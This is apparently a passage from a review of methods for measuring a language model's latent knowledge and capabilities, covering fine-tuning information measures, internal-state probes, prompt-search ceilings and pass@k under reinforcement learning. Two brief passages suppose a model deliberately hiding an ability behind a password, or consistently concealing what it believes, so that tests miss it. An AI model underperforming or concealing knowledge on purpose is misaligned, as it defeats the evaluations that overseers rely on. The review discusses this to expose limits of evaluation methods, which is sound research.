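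Suppose two invented tasks have 100 training examples each, and on both the model's loss per answer starts at 2 bits and ends at 0.5. On the first task, the loss drops to 0.5 after five examples, so the total is 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.5 = 57.5 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.5 = 50 bits leaves 7.5. On the second task, the loss falls steadily over all 100 examples and averages 1.25 bits, so the total is 125 bits and the same subtraction leaves 75. The model absorbs ten times as much information on the second task, even though its starting and final performance are the same on both.

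A few bits of information can make a large difference if the model only has to work out which of its abilities to use. Suppose it is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules and sees an answer that only one of them would produce. That answer provides 10 bits, enough to identify the rule. If the model had none of the rules, it would have to learn one from examples, which normally takes much more information.

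Donoway and colleagues also varied whether the model already had the ability. When they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation, it needed about 10 to 100 times less information for the target task. When they randomly shuffled the answers, the measured information fell to nearly zero. *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML 2026, reports the same distinction between eliciting and teaching across several model families and tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions.

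The measure applies to SFT but not yet to RL, and it depends on the training procedure as well as the model. The model also absorbs information when it learns a format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that covers both prompts and fine-tuning. It is the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it can use the model's weights. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a set of changes to the weights. Standard software libraries and the work of finding the program don't count towards its length.

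On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. None of the three pretrained models tested had scored above 29.6% without help. A 151-kilobyte program raised Olmo3-32B only to 78.4%. The amount of information needed therefore depends on the target score, and a small program can bring out most of a skill even when the last few points take far more information.

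After post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The developers had included GSM8K's training questions in post-training, which may explain part of the effect.

No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so every figure is an upper bound. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, the GSM8K score levelled off only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model. A much shorter program may exist that the researchers did not find, so this result doesn't show that the model lacked the ability. Finding a short program would be good evidence that the model contributed most of the skill.

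Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the measure to dangerous tasks before a developer releases a model's weights. If the shortest program that does the task is about as long without the weights as with them, releasing the weights does not make the task easier. But this comparison requires estimating the length of a program that does the task without any model. They say this is difficult, and they did not attempt it.

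## Measurements from a model's internal states

Probing a model's internal states does not change its weights, while fine-tuning changes the model it is meant to measure, even when researchers limit the training to a few bits. If a probe separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output does, the model may know more than its output shows. But the probe may also score well by relying on a simpler pattern that correlates with correctness.

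### Training and testing a correctness probe

At each layer, a model represents the text up to a given token as a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a probability that the answer is correct. Researchers fit the weights to examples already marked right or wrong. They usually train a probe for each layer they record, choose the one that performs best on a second set of questions, and report its score on a third.

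If researchers train a probe on a collection of a model's answers marked right or wrong, most of the right ones come from questions the model knows and most of the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe can then learn to recognise familiar questions without being able to tell apart two answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid this in *Inside-Out* by training on 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the correct answer as one example, then sampled more answers until they got a wrong one.

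Researchers often score probes by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. When the answers come from many questions, a probe can get a high AUC even if its scores depend only on the question. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right, and the probe can only tell easy questions from hard ones. In 81% of the pairs, the correct answer comes from an easy question and the wrong one from a hard question, so the probe ranks them correctly. In another 18%, both questions are equally hard and the probe is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore 0.90.

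Real probes seem to rely heavily on such clues. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. The probes generally did about as well when they read a different model's internal states, because models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems. Where only one was right, a model's own states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that internal states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt.

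### Ruling out easier explanations

A probe with thousands of weights may memorise its training examples. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with a control task. For a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and trains a control probe of the same kind to predict those labels. The model can't have encoded the random labels, so a control probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels, that is weak evidence about the model when the control probe scores 90%. If the control probe scores only 55%, the internal states probably contributed much more.

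Control tasks don't detect shortcuts that also work on new examples, so researchers need other controls for those. If right answers tend to be longer than wrong ones, a probe that measures length will do well on any number of new questions and still fail to predict random labels.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave models a numbered list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. The arguments used 30 logical patterns, each written out on 20 topics. Each of the 600 arguments appeared in two trials, one with the true conclusion and one with a single change to it, usually a negation. They trained the probe on 29 patterns, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested every pattern. If they had split the 1,200 trials at random, the training data would have included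 every pattern, and the probe could have learned what each pattern's true conclusions look like.

They also removed the premises from the prompt. Without them, nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows, yet the probe's AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82. Negating a conclusion often makes it sound implausible, and the AUC without premises was 0.93 on negations alone. When the altered conclusion used the same words but swapped who did what to whom, the AUC was 0.59 without the premises and 0.92 with them. The results on swapped roles are much better evidence that the model had checked the argument than the results on negations.

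Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of difficulty, but a probe can still rely on other shortcuts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that read partly written answers before the result appeared. It scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and features of the question. But in a second set of pairs, the result appeared later in the correct answer than in the wrong one 78% of the time, and the probe's signal followed this difference in timing.

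### Factual knowledge in *Inside-Out*

Gekhman and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to a way of scoring answers, as K, the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A question can have several correct answers, such as "NYC" and "New York City". Suppose two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three incorrect ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The first correct answer scores higher than all three incorrect ones and the second scores higher than two, so the correct answer scores higher in five of the six pairs and K is 0.83.

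They calculated K from a linear probe and from three scores that use only the model's output. The first two scores are the probability that the model would write the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. The third, called P(True), is the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to judge it. They conclude that the model has hidden knowledge if K is higher with the probe than with any of the three output scores.

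They tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, asking who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which record label represents an artist. They chose these questions because the answers are hard to guess and easy to mark. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and had another model mark them. For 64% of the questions, the model did not produce the reference answer from the database, so they added it.

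The probe gave a higher K than any output score for every model and every kind of question. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score (for example, 0.70 instead of 0.50). The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output score, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them, even without a probe.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma was far more likely to answer "BMW" than anything else. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Scoring answers by the probability that Gemma would write them ranked the correct answer higher in three of the eight pairs, and scoring them by P(True) did so in five. The probe did so in all eight,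 although Gemma had not written "Volvo Buses" in any of 1,000 samples.

On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer first even though the model had never generated it. The share falls to 7.2% if we count only questions where the model also never produced a correct answer in any other wording and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck probably explains few of these cases. The numbers of answers that Gekhman and colleagues marked imply an average of more than 200 different wrong answers per marriage question, so a random ranking would seldom put the right one first.

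They then used the probe to choose one of the 1,000 sampled answers. The table gives the average accuracy of the three models.

| How the answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary answer, with no sampling | 21.2% |
| The most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| The sample with the highest probability | 22.3% |
| The sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| The highest probe score, after adding the reference answer | 32.0% |
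| A correct sample whenever there was one | 44.3% |

Choosing by probe score improved on the ordinary answer by 12%, or 2.5 percentage points. It would have gained another 40%, or 8.3 points, if the model had generated the answers that the probe would have chosen. Hidden knowledge, as measured by K, was also a poor guide to the practical gain. Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet choosing by probe score raised its accuracy by only one point, from 22.7% to 23.7%. Llama had the smallest gap and gained 3.3 points. This can happen because K rises whenever a correct answer moves above any wrong one, even if another wrong answer still ranks first and the user gets no benefit.

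### A model that answers YES every time

Villuri and colleagues found a much simpler cause for a large gap between internal states and answers. On their logic task, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES on all 1,200 trials. Its accuracy was therefore exactly 50%, no better than guessing, but a probe on its internal states had an AUC of 0.96.

They then looked at the output margin, the model's score for YES minus its score for NO. If the model has to choose between the two, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was above zero on every trial, but it was usually higher when the conclusion followed. For example, hypothetical margins of 3.4 for a valid conclusion and 2.5 for an invalid one would both produce a YES, even though the valid conclusion has the higher margin. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, without any probe or training.

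Changing the threshold recovered much of this information. Villuri and colleagues used 29 of the argument patterns to choose a new threshold, about 2.9 instead of zero, and applied it to the remaining one, which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median margin also gave 81%, and required no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions were valid. Putting four worked examples in the prompt gave 81% too. The examples moved the average margin from 4.6 standard deviations above zero to almost exactly zero but largely preserved the ranking of the trials. Letting the model reason at length before answering gave 90%, so the reasoning probably did more than correct the threshold.

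| Measurement on the logic task | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The larger models' margins were nearly as informative as the probe. The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's mainly because 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids that problem.

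A small difference remained. The 4B model got 82 of 1,200 trials wrong, and a probe gave the right verdict on about 52 of those (63%). But the probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it made about 60 errors, of which about 30 must have been on trials the model got right. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's would therefore have gained only about 22 trials.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a model's answers are no better than guessing. The model is miscalibrated if the margin ranks right and wrong conclusions well but the threshold is misplaced, so moving the threshold repairs the answers. Its knowledge is concealed if a probe can find it but the margin performs close to chance, in which case a tester needs access to the internal states. Its knowledge is absent if the probe and the margin both score low, although this only means that no linear probe found more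 than the margin already contained. On the logic task, the 0.6B model is mostly miscalibrated, with a little concealed knowledge.

They tested these distinctions on mazes. The model read a list of an ant's moves on a grid and was asked whether the ant ended at a stated position. The wrong positions were the correct end points of other trials, so the stated position alone didn't indicate the answer, and a probe given only that position had an AUC of exactly 0.50. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the internal-state probe's was 0.58, so the probe found almost no information about the answer. On paths of two or three moves, the margin's AUC was 0.59 and the probe's was 0.70.

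On the short mazes, the margin accounted for only about 43% of the probe's lead over guessing, compared with 83% in the 0.6B model and 98% in the 4B model on the logic task. This weakens the claim that most hidden knowledge is already in the output. The share that reaches the output may be smaller when the model can only partly solve the task, which is when a tester is most likely to wonder what it knows.

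Villuri and colleagues also had models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to how most earlier studies used probes. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe. Under strict marking, the features' AUC for the 4B model was 0.95, and the probe's was 0.82. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a reader could often spot a wrong answer without knowing any logic. Marking answers by keywords made this problem worse because the marks then depended partly on how the text looked, and anything that recorded its look could predict them. These results don't rule out hidden knowledge in the internal states, but a probe's high AUC in this setting isn't evidence of it.

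### How far this undercuts *Inside-Out*

A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on how the answers to a single question are ranked, and moving a threshold doesn't change that ranking. Their comparison also included an equivalent of the output margin, P(True). The model had to reply A for correct or B for incorrect, and they calculated the probability of A from those two tokens alone. If m is the score for A minus the score for B, this probability is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which rises whenever m rises, so P(True) and the margin rank answers identically. The probe beat P(True) in all 12 combinations of model and question type.

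However, the letters may have made the margin less informative. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUC of the 4B model's margin fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. P(True) can't have failed that badly in *Inside-Out*, since it was the best of the output scores, but asking for a word instead of a letter might have narrowed the gap. Worked examples might have narrowed it too, since the probe learned from 2,000 marked questions and the output scores learned from none.

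*Inside-Out* also has no baseline that uses only the answer text. This matters less than for written conclusions, because the candidates were mostly short names of the same type and half-finished answers were rare. But when Gekhman and colleagues added a reference answer by hand, it was the only candidate that came from the database instead of the model. In training, all the correct examples matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong ones came from very random sampling. The probe could therefore have learned to score tidy, database-style names higher. In the Volvo example, it gave "Volvo Buses", the database's wording, a probability of 0.47 and the equally correct "Volvo" only 0.08. A classifier trained on the answer text alone would show how much of the 9% figure could come from wording.

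The subject matter also differs. Any capable model can work out whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but models differ in which books' authors they have stored. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage for a model's own states on factual questions but not on maths, which suggests that the factual questions used in *Inside-Out* are a likely place to find hidden knowledge. The output-margin results give good reason to distrust claims of hidden knowledge that rest on wrong yes-or-no answers, or on probes that read a model's own writing. They leave most of the *Inside-Out* gap unexplained, but they suggest ways to test whether it is as large as 40%.

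### What a request requires

Probes can also read properties of a task before the model has written anything. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether internal states show what a user's request requires. They sorted requests into eight classes, one for each combination of three properties: whether each request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as by making a booking. They trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others, using four models with 7 to 9 billion weights.

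The probes got all three properties right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. When Choo and colleagues explained the classes to the same models, gave them four examples and asked them to classify the requests in words, the models got only 54% to 69% right. They conclude that the information is present in the internal states but that the models don't reliably express it.

Much of this gap may come from learning the classification scheme. Choo and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on only the text of the same 1,600 requests, and the best of them got 86% right. Llama 3.1 8B got 68% when asked and its probe got 94%, so a classifier with no access to the model closed 18 of the 26 points. The scheme has rules that four examples can't fully convey, such as counting a request to find a hotel as changing nothing, even if the user obviously wants to book one.

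The probes picked up more than surface wording. On 220 requests with misleading clues, such as a report called "Current Stock" that already contained the number the user wanted, the probes got about 60% right and the text classifiers got at most 39%. But an estimate of a model's ceiling would require measuring whether the model can do a calculation, and the experiment measured only whether its states show that a task needs one.

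### Checking knowledge against the training data

For most models, outsiders can't tell whether a wrong answer means that the fact was missing from the training data or that the model fails to produce a fact that was there. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, so they could count how often each person, place or other subject appeared in that data. They compared very common subjects with subjects whose names appeared exactly once, and wrote four-choice questions from the passages that mention them.

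On subjects that appeared once, the 7B model answered 54% of the questions correctly, while a linear probe for correctness scored 84%. The 32B model answered 68% correctly, and its probe also scored 84%. Ye, Kim and colleagues interpret the gap as knowledge that the models store but fail to retrieve, and they infer that larger models fail this way less often.

The size of this gap means little, because the two scores measure different things. On common subjects, the 32B model answered 92% of the questions correctly and its probe scored 72%, but this doesn't mean the model says more than it knows. Ye, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the values are not directly comparable and rely mainly on how each measure ranks the conditions. A probe may also detect that an answer is wrong even when the internal states don't contain the right one. Gekhman and colleagues gave this as a reason to rank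 all the candidate answers to a question instead of classifying single answers.

The results from prompting are easier to interpret. Five worked examples raised the 7B model's accuracy from 54% to 63% on subjects that had appeared once in its training data. They added only 2 to 4 points on news from after the model's release. The examples did not contain the facts being tested, so the larger gain probably came from knowledge the model already had. We can't determine how much more it knows from the training data, because a model may retain nothing from a sentence it read once. Counting exact names also misses facts that the data express in other words.

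### Knowledge that a probe misses

A linear probe can miss knowledge that the model represents nonlinearly. In the two-coin example from the theory of usable information, a linear observer gets no information about the answer from two bits that together determine it. There is little evidence that linear probes miss information about correctness in this way in practice. Ashuach and colleagues repeated all their experiments with small neural networks as probes and got similar results. This makes it less likely that their linear probes missed much, but it doesn't rule out knowledge that neither kind of probe could learn to detect from the available examples.

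A more common problem is that a probe trained on one task may not work on another. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found that probes for truthfulness worked across tasks only when the tasks needed similar skills. Servedio (2025) adds that many earlier studies used artificial true and false statements, so their probes may not work on text that models write.

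Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for the direction in a model's internal states that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The directions for school science questions and for common misconceptions were nearly unrelated in most of their models. In three small models, the science direction improved accuracy on the misconceptions by 5 to 13 points over a standard probability score, while a direction fitted to the misconceptions improved it by 38 to 45. They have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may no longer stand by the size of these gains. The original version reported that the science direction did not help choose among answers the model had written itself. If directions differ this much between tasks, a tester who trains a probe on harmless questions and finds nothing on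 dangerous ones has learned little about what the model knows of the dangerous ones.

Some errors may be indistinguishable from knowledge in a model's internal states. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when a false answer draws on things the model associates with the subject, the model's internal states largely overlap with those for true answers, and standard detection methods fail. There is no reason to expect a model that has learned a false fact to represent it differently from a true one.

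Probes also miss anything the model hasn't worked out yet. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, report that Llama 3.1 8B solved 9% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K when it had to answer at once and 85% when it could write out its reasoning. A probe that reads the internal states just after the question would look for an answer the model usually hasn't calculated yet. Similarly, the low scores on long mazes show only that the model can't keep track of the ant without writing anything down.

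### Information the model may never use

A model's internal states can contain information that plays no part in its answers, so a high probe score does not show that the model uses that information. Choo and colleagues, for example, did not test whether their models choose a tool using the properties of a request that a probe can read. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the internal states and see whether the answer changes.

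Mehrafarin and Konstas ran each question from 25 reasoning tasks twice, once with written reasoning and once with a direct answer. They then took the internal state at each token of the reasoning and substituted it for the last state before the direct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, 17% of these replacements made the model answer correctly. A linear probe predicted which states would produce a correct answer with an average AUC of 0.84.

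For each question, they next averaged the states that had worked and subtracted half the average of those that had not. They rotated the last state before the direct answer once, to point in the resulting direction, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

The researchers used the correct answers to decide which states had worked, so the 85% is not an estimate of what the model knows. Llama wrote about 197 tokens of reasoning per question, which gave them nearly 200 chances to find a state that led to the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, some states would lead to the right answer even if the model didn't know it. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46%, even on the questions the directions came from. The experiment shows that a small change to one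 internal state can produce the right answer, but not that anyone could find the change without already knowing that answer.

Information that the model never uses can still be useful to someone else. A person with the weights and a few thousand labelled examples can train a probe to choose among the model's answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did for a gain of 2.5 points. The probe could also pick out answers that the model recognises but is unlikely to generate however often it is asked, but these candidates would have to come from another source, such as a list of authors or a second model.

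## Searches over prompts and repeated answers

Most users can only reword a request or repeat it, because they can't read a model's internal states or retrain its weights. Researchers use both methods to estimate the upper bound of what a model knows about a task. They search for the best prompt, or they count how many problems the model solves at least once in many attempts.

### Estimating the score of the best prompt

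A prompt search ends with the best prompt it found, and a better one may exist. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, try to estimate how much better. They break prompts into short fragments, such as an instruction to leave out filler words, and proceed in four steps:

1. Collect fragments by searching the web, by asking a language model for suggestions, and by extracting the edits that GEPA, an existing program for improving prompts, made in its own runs.
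2. Add each fragment alone to a starting prompt and measure the change in score on 100 test items. Then add the helpful ones together, best first, up to a limit of 48, and keep the version that scores highest. Finally, delete any fragment whose removal costs nothing and retry those left out.
3. Estimate how many fragments the collection has missed.
4. Fit a curve to the scores recorded as the prompt grew, and extend it to the estimated total number of fragments.

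The third step uses capture–recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If most species in a survey turned up only once, many others probably remain unseen. With S distinct fragments, of which f₁ turned up exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimated total is:

N = S + f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1))

For S = 40, f₁ = 10 and f₂ = 5, this gives 40 + 90/12 = 47.5, so the search has probably missed seven or eight fragments. If 30 of the 40 had turned up only once, with f₂ still 5, the estimate would be 112.5. The formula tends to underestimate the total.

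For the fourth step, suppose the score with k fragments follows the invented curve 70% − 30%/k. The score is 69.25% at 40 fragments and 69.37% at 47.5, so the missing fragments would add about a tenth of a point. The estimated ceiling is 70%, because the curve can never exceed it.

On six benchmarks with Qwen3-8B, the method's prompts beat GEPA's by 3.5 to 7.7 percentage points on four and did not differ significantly on the other two. Results can also vary widely between runs of the same search. Three runs of GEPA on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles, ended at 56.7%, 41.3% and 40.2%, so a tester who ran it only once could have reported a ceiling 16 points too low.

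Spangher and colleagues checked the extrapolation by fitting the curve to the first part of each search and predicting the rest. The median error was about 2 points up to eight fragments ahead and about 3 points beyond that. However, later prompts scored above the fitted ceiling 27% of the time, against a target of 5%. They then required the ceiling to be at least as high as the best score already observed. With at least eight scores to fit, later prompts exceeded the new ceiling only 2.4% of the time over the next eight fragments, though the rate was still 8.9% on one benchmark. But on five of the six benchmarks, the corrected ceiling is the best score the search had already reached, so the extrapolation adds only evidence that the search had levelled off.

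The estimated number of fragments is also sensitive to which model proposes them. On the same benchmark, it was 337 with Qwen3-8B and 1,061 with a frontier model. The missing fragments may also add more points than the curve implies. On HotpotQA, fragments that turned up once added 2.7 points on average, compared with 0.4 for those that turned up three or more times.

The estimate's main limitation is that it covers only prompts that these ways of collecting fragments could produce. It leaves out changes of tone or persona, which don't break down into fragments. Spangher and colleagues describe the result as the limit of continued sampling from the same process, "never a bound over all prompts". They also tested 120 pairs of fragments that had not helped on their own and found none that clearly helped together, but they did not test larger groups. This kind of search would miss a password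 that unlocks a hidden ability, because nobody is likely to suggest it and no part of it helps by itself. A low prompt ceiling is therefore weak evidence that a model has no deliberately hidden ability.

### Examples in place of instructions

A model can get a factual question wrong because it misinterpreted the instruction. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by removing the instruction. To ask for Einstein's birth year, they gave the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue.

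Wu and colleagues' example of the physicist Peter Grünberg, born in 1939, shows why the number of examples matters. After one example of a name and year, Llama 2 7B continued Grünberg's name with 2007, the year he won the Nobel Prize. After four correct examples, it wrote 1939. When three of the four examples had wrong years, it wrote 2007 again. The fact was in the weights, but one example did not make clear which year the list called for. Wu and colleagues settled on 50 examples. Including made-up people did little harm, but wrong years for real people lowered the model's confidence in the right answers around them.

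On four open models, these lists brought out 61% of the facts tested, compared with 45% for prompts written by people and 32% for prompts found by automatic search. When the models only had to rank the right answer above 99 alternatives, the lists reached 78% and the prompts written by people reached 71%. The lead fell from 16 points to 7, which suggests that more than half of the original lead came from making the answer format clear.

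Removing the instruction also removes one way the tester can give away part of the answer. In earlier work, the wording "is elected" elicited more correct political offices than "has the position of". Wu and colleagues point out that "elected" rules out jobs such as professor, so some of the improvement may have come from the hint.

Wu and colleagues then tested 49 open models on 20,000 facts. In almost every case, the version trained to follow instructions scored lower than the base model it came from, and most of the facts it got right were ones the base model also got right. They conclude that this training reduces how much knowledge testers can extract. The training may not have erased the facts, since Ye and colleagues recovered lost accuracy by restoring a fine-tuned model's original weights. The test may also favour base models, because a bare list of names and years looks more like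 the web text they were trained on than like a user's request. Either way, a chat model's score is not a reliable upper bound on what someone could extract if they can download the base version.

A larger model's score isn't a reliable upper bound for a smaller model either, at least on individual facts. Llama 2 70B got more facts right overall than the 7B version, but it missed about 20% of the facts that the smaller model got right.

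### Asking a model for a probability

Testers can also ask a model for the probability that something is true. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured how much such an answer reveals. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a hidden-role party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked 16 separate questions about each case. In the game, for instance, they asked how likely it was that a certain player was the werewolf, whether the model would vote to eliminate that player, and whether it would accept a bet at given odds.

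They then fitted a statistical model in which a single number between 0 and 1, the inferred belief, influences all 16 answers, with some noise. If the number inferred from some answers predicts the others well, it makes sense to treat the language model as if it held a belief. The prediction worked well for the most capable language models and much less well for weak ones.

For the best models, the probability stated in answer to a single question achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the belief inferred from all the other answers. For weak models, it achieved much less. Performance here means how far each beats chance at ranking pairs of cases. If the inferred belief ranked 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability ranked 86% correctly, the share would be (86 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 90%.

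Asking a strong model directly may therefore reveal most of what a long series of questions would. But Smolin and Wilder inferred the belief only from what the models wrote. If a model concealed something consistently in all 16 answers, the stated probability would match the inferred belief, and both would be misleading. They also did not compare either one with a probe. Gekhman and colleagues made that comparison on small models and found that a probe judged a model's answers better than the model itself did.

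A single reply can also be unrepresentative. In two of the models, about half of the variation in the stated probability for the same case depended on which line of reasoning the model happened to write first. A tester should therefore ask several times and look at the spread of the answers.

### What many attempts measure

Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The formula for pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k, then gives:

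| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one right answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 128 | 12% |
| 256 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A program that picks integers from 0 to 999 at random would get exactly these scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers all lie in that range. Researchers often study the limits of models on AIME with k in the hundreds, so they need to compare their results with this baseline.

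In practice, testers draw n answers, count the c right ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of k of them includes at least one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If a model gets one answer right out of 256, even by luck, its estimated pass@128 on that problem is 50%, because half of all selections of 128 answers include the correct one.

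A model that fails every sampled attempt may still be able to do the task. After 256 attempts without a success, a tester can be 95% confident only that the chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%. If that chance were 1.1%, 1,000 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Repeated sampling also misses answers that a model can recognise but almost never generates.

Pass@k assumes a checker that always finds a right answer if there is one. In best-of-n, a selector has to choose which answer to submit, so the result depends on the selector. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones, then submits an accepted answer at random. From 1,000 attempts by the model in the table, it would accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so its submission would be right about 9% of the time, while pass@1,000 is 63%. With 10,000 attempts, pass@k would reach nearly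 100%, but best-of-n would stay at about 9% because the selector would accept about ten times as many right answers and ten times as many wrong ones.

Gekhman and colleagues' probe selected a right answer only slightly more than half as often as a perfect selector would have. Pass@k therefore approximates usable ability only when the user can check each attempt.

### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

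Reinforcement learning (RL) with automatically checked answers has greatly improved models at mathematics and programming. Much of the interest in pass@k comes from a dispute over whether this training teaches models new abilities or only makes them produce more often what they could already produce occasionally. If it only does the second, a model's pass@k before RL should be a ceiling on its performance afterward.

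Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that RL mostly makes models more likely to find answers they could already reach. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. Nearly all the problems that a trained model could solve were ones its base model could also solve.

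Guessing could have inflated the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. The base model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school maths problems and for five of the six clear cases on AIME 2024. Programming tests, which are nearly impossible to pass by luck, showed the same crossover. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the result, although the AIME sample is very small.

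For the kind of RL that Yue and colleagues studied, the base model's pass@k was a good guide to the limit. They also used it as an upper bound for judging training methods. With six RL algorithms, the trained model's score on one attempt was 43 to 44 points below the base model's pass@256, which they took as a sign that RL is far from optimal. This comparison is less convincing, because pass@256 assumes a perfect checker and the single-attempt score uses none. There may be no training method that can close the gap, and raising the number of attempts from 256 to 1,024 would widen it without changing either model.

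They also found that distillation, or training on a stronger model's worked solutions, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k. Base pass@k therefore does not limit what training in general can achieve, and later studies tested whether RL could exceed it too.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built puzzles from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players design machines that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a written notation for the machines, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, the machine must accept any tape that contains a given colour sequence. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, and all 12,800 failed, so its average chance of success per attempt was very probably below 0.03%.

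Ordinary RL made no progress because no attempt ever earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore first rewarded partial success, measured by the share of test cases a machine handled correctly. This helped for about 100 training steps, but progress then levelled off with almost no complete solutions. They then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved all 100 test puzzles.

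This result shows that a base model's pass@128 does not limit what the model can do after RL. Even a tester who tried RL could still have missed the ability by starting with the strict reward or stopping after 400 steps. The success rates do not show whether the ability was latent. At the study's usual 768 attempts per step, the long plateau alone covered about 350,000 graded attempts, which may have taught the model a method it lacked or led it to combine skills it already had.

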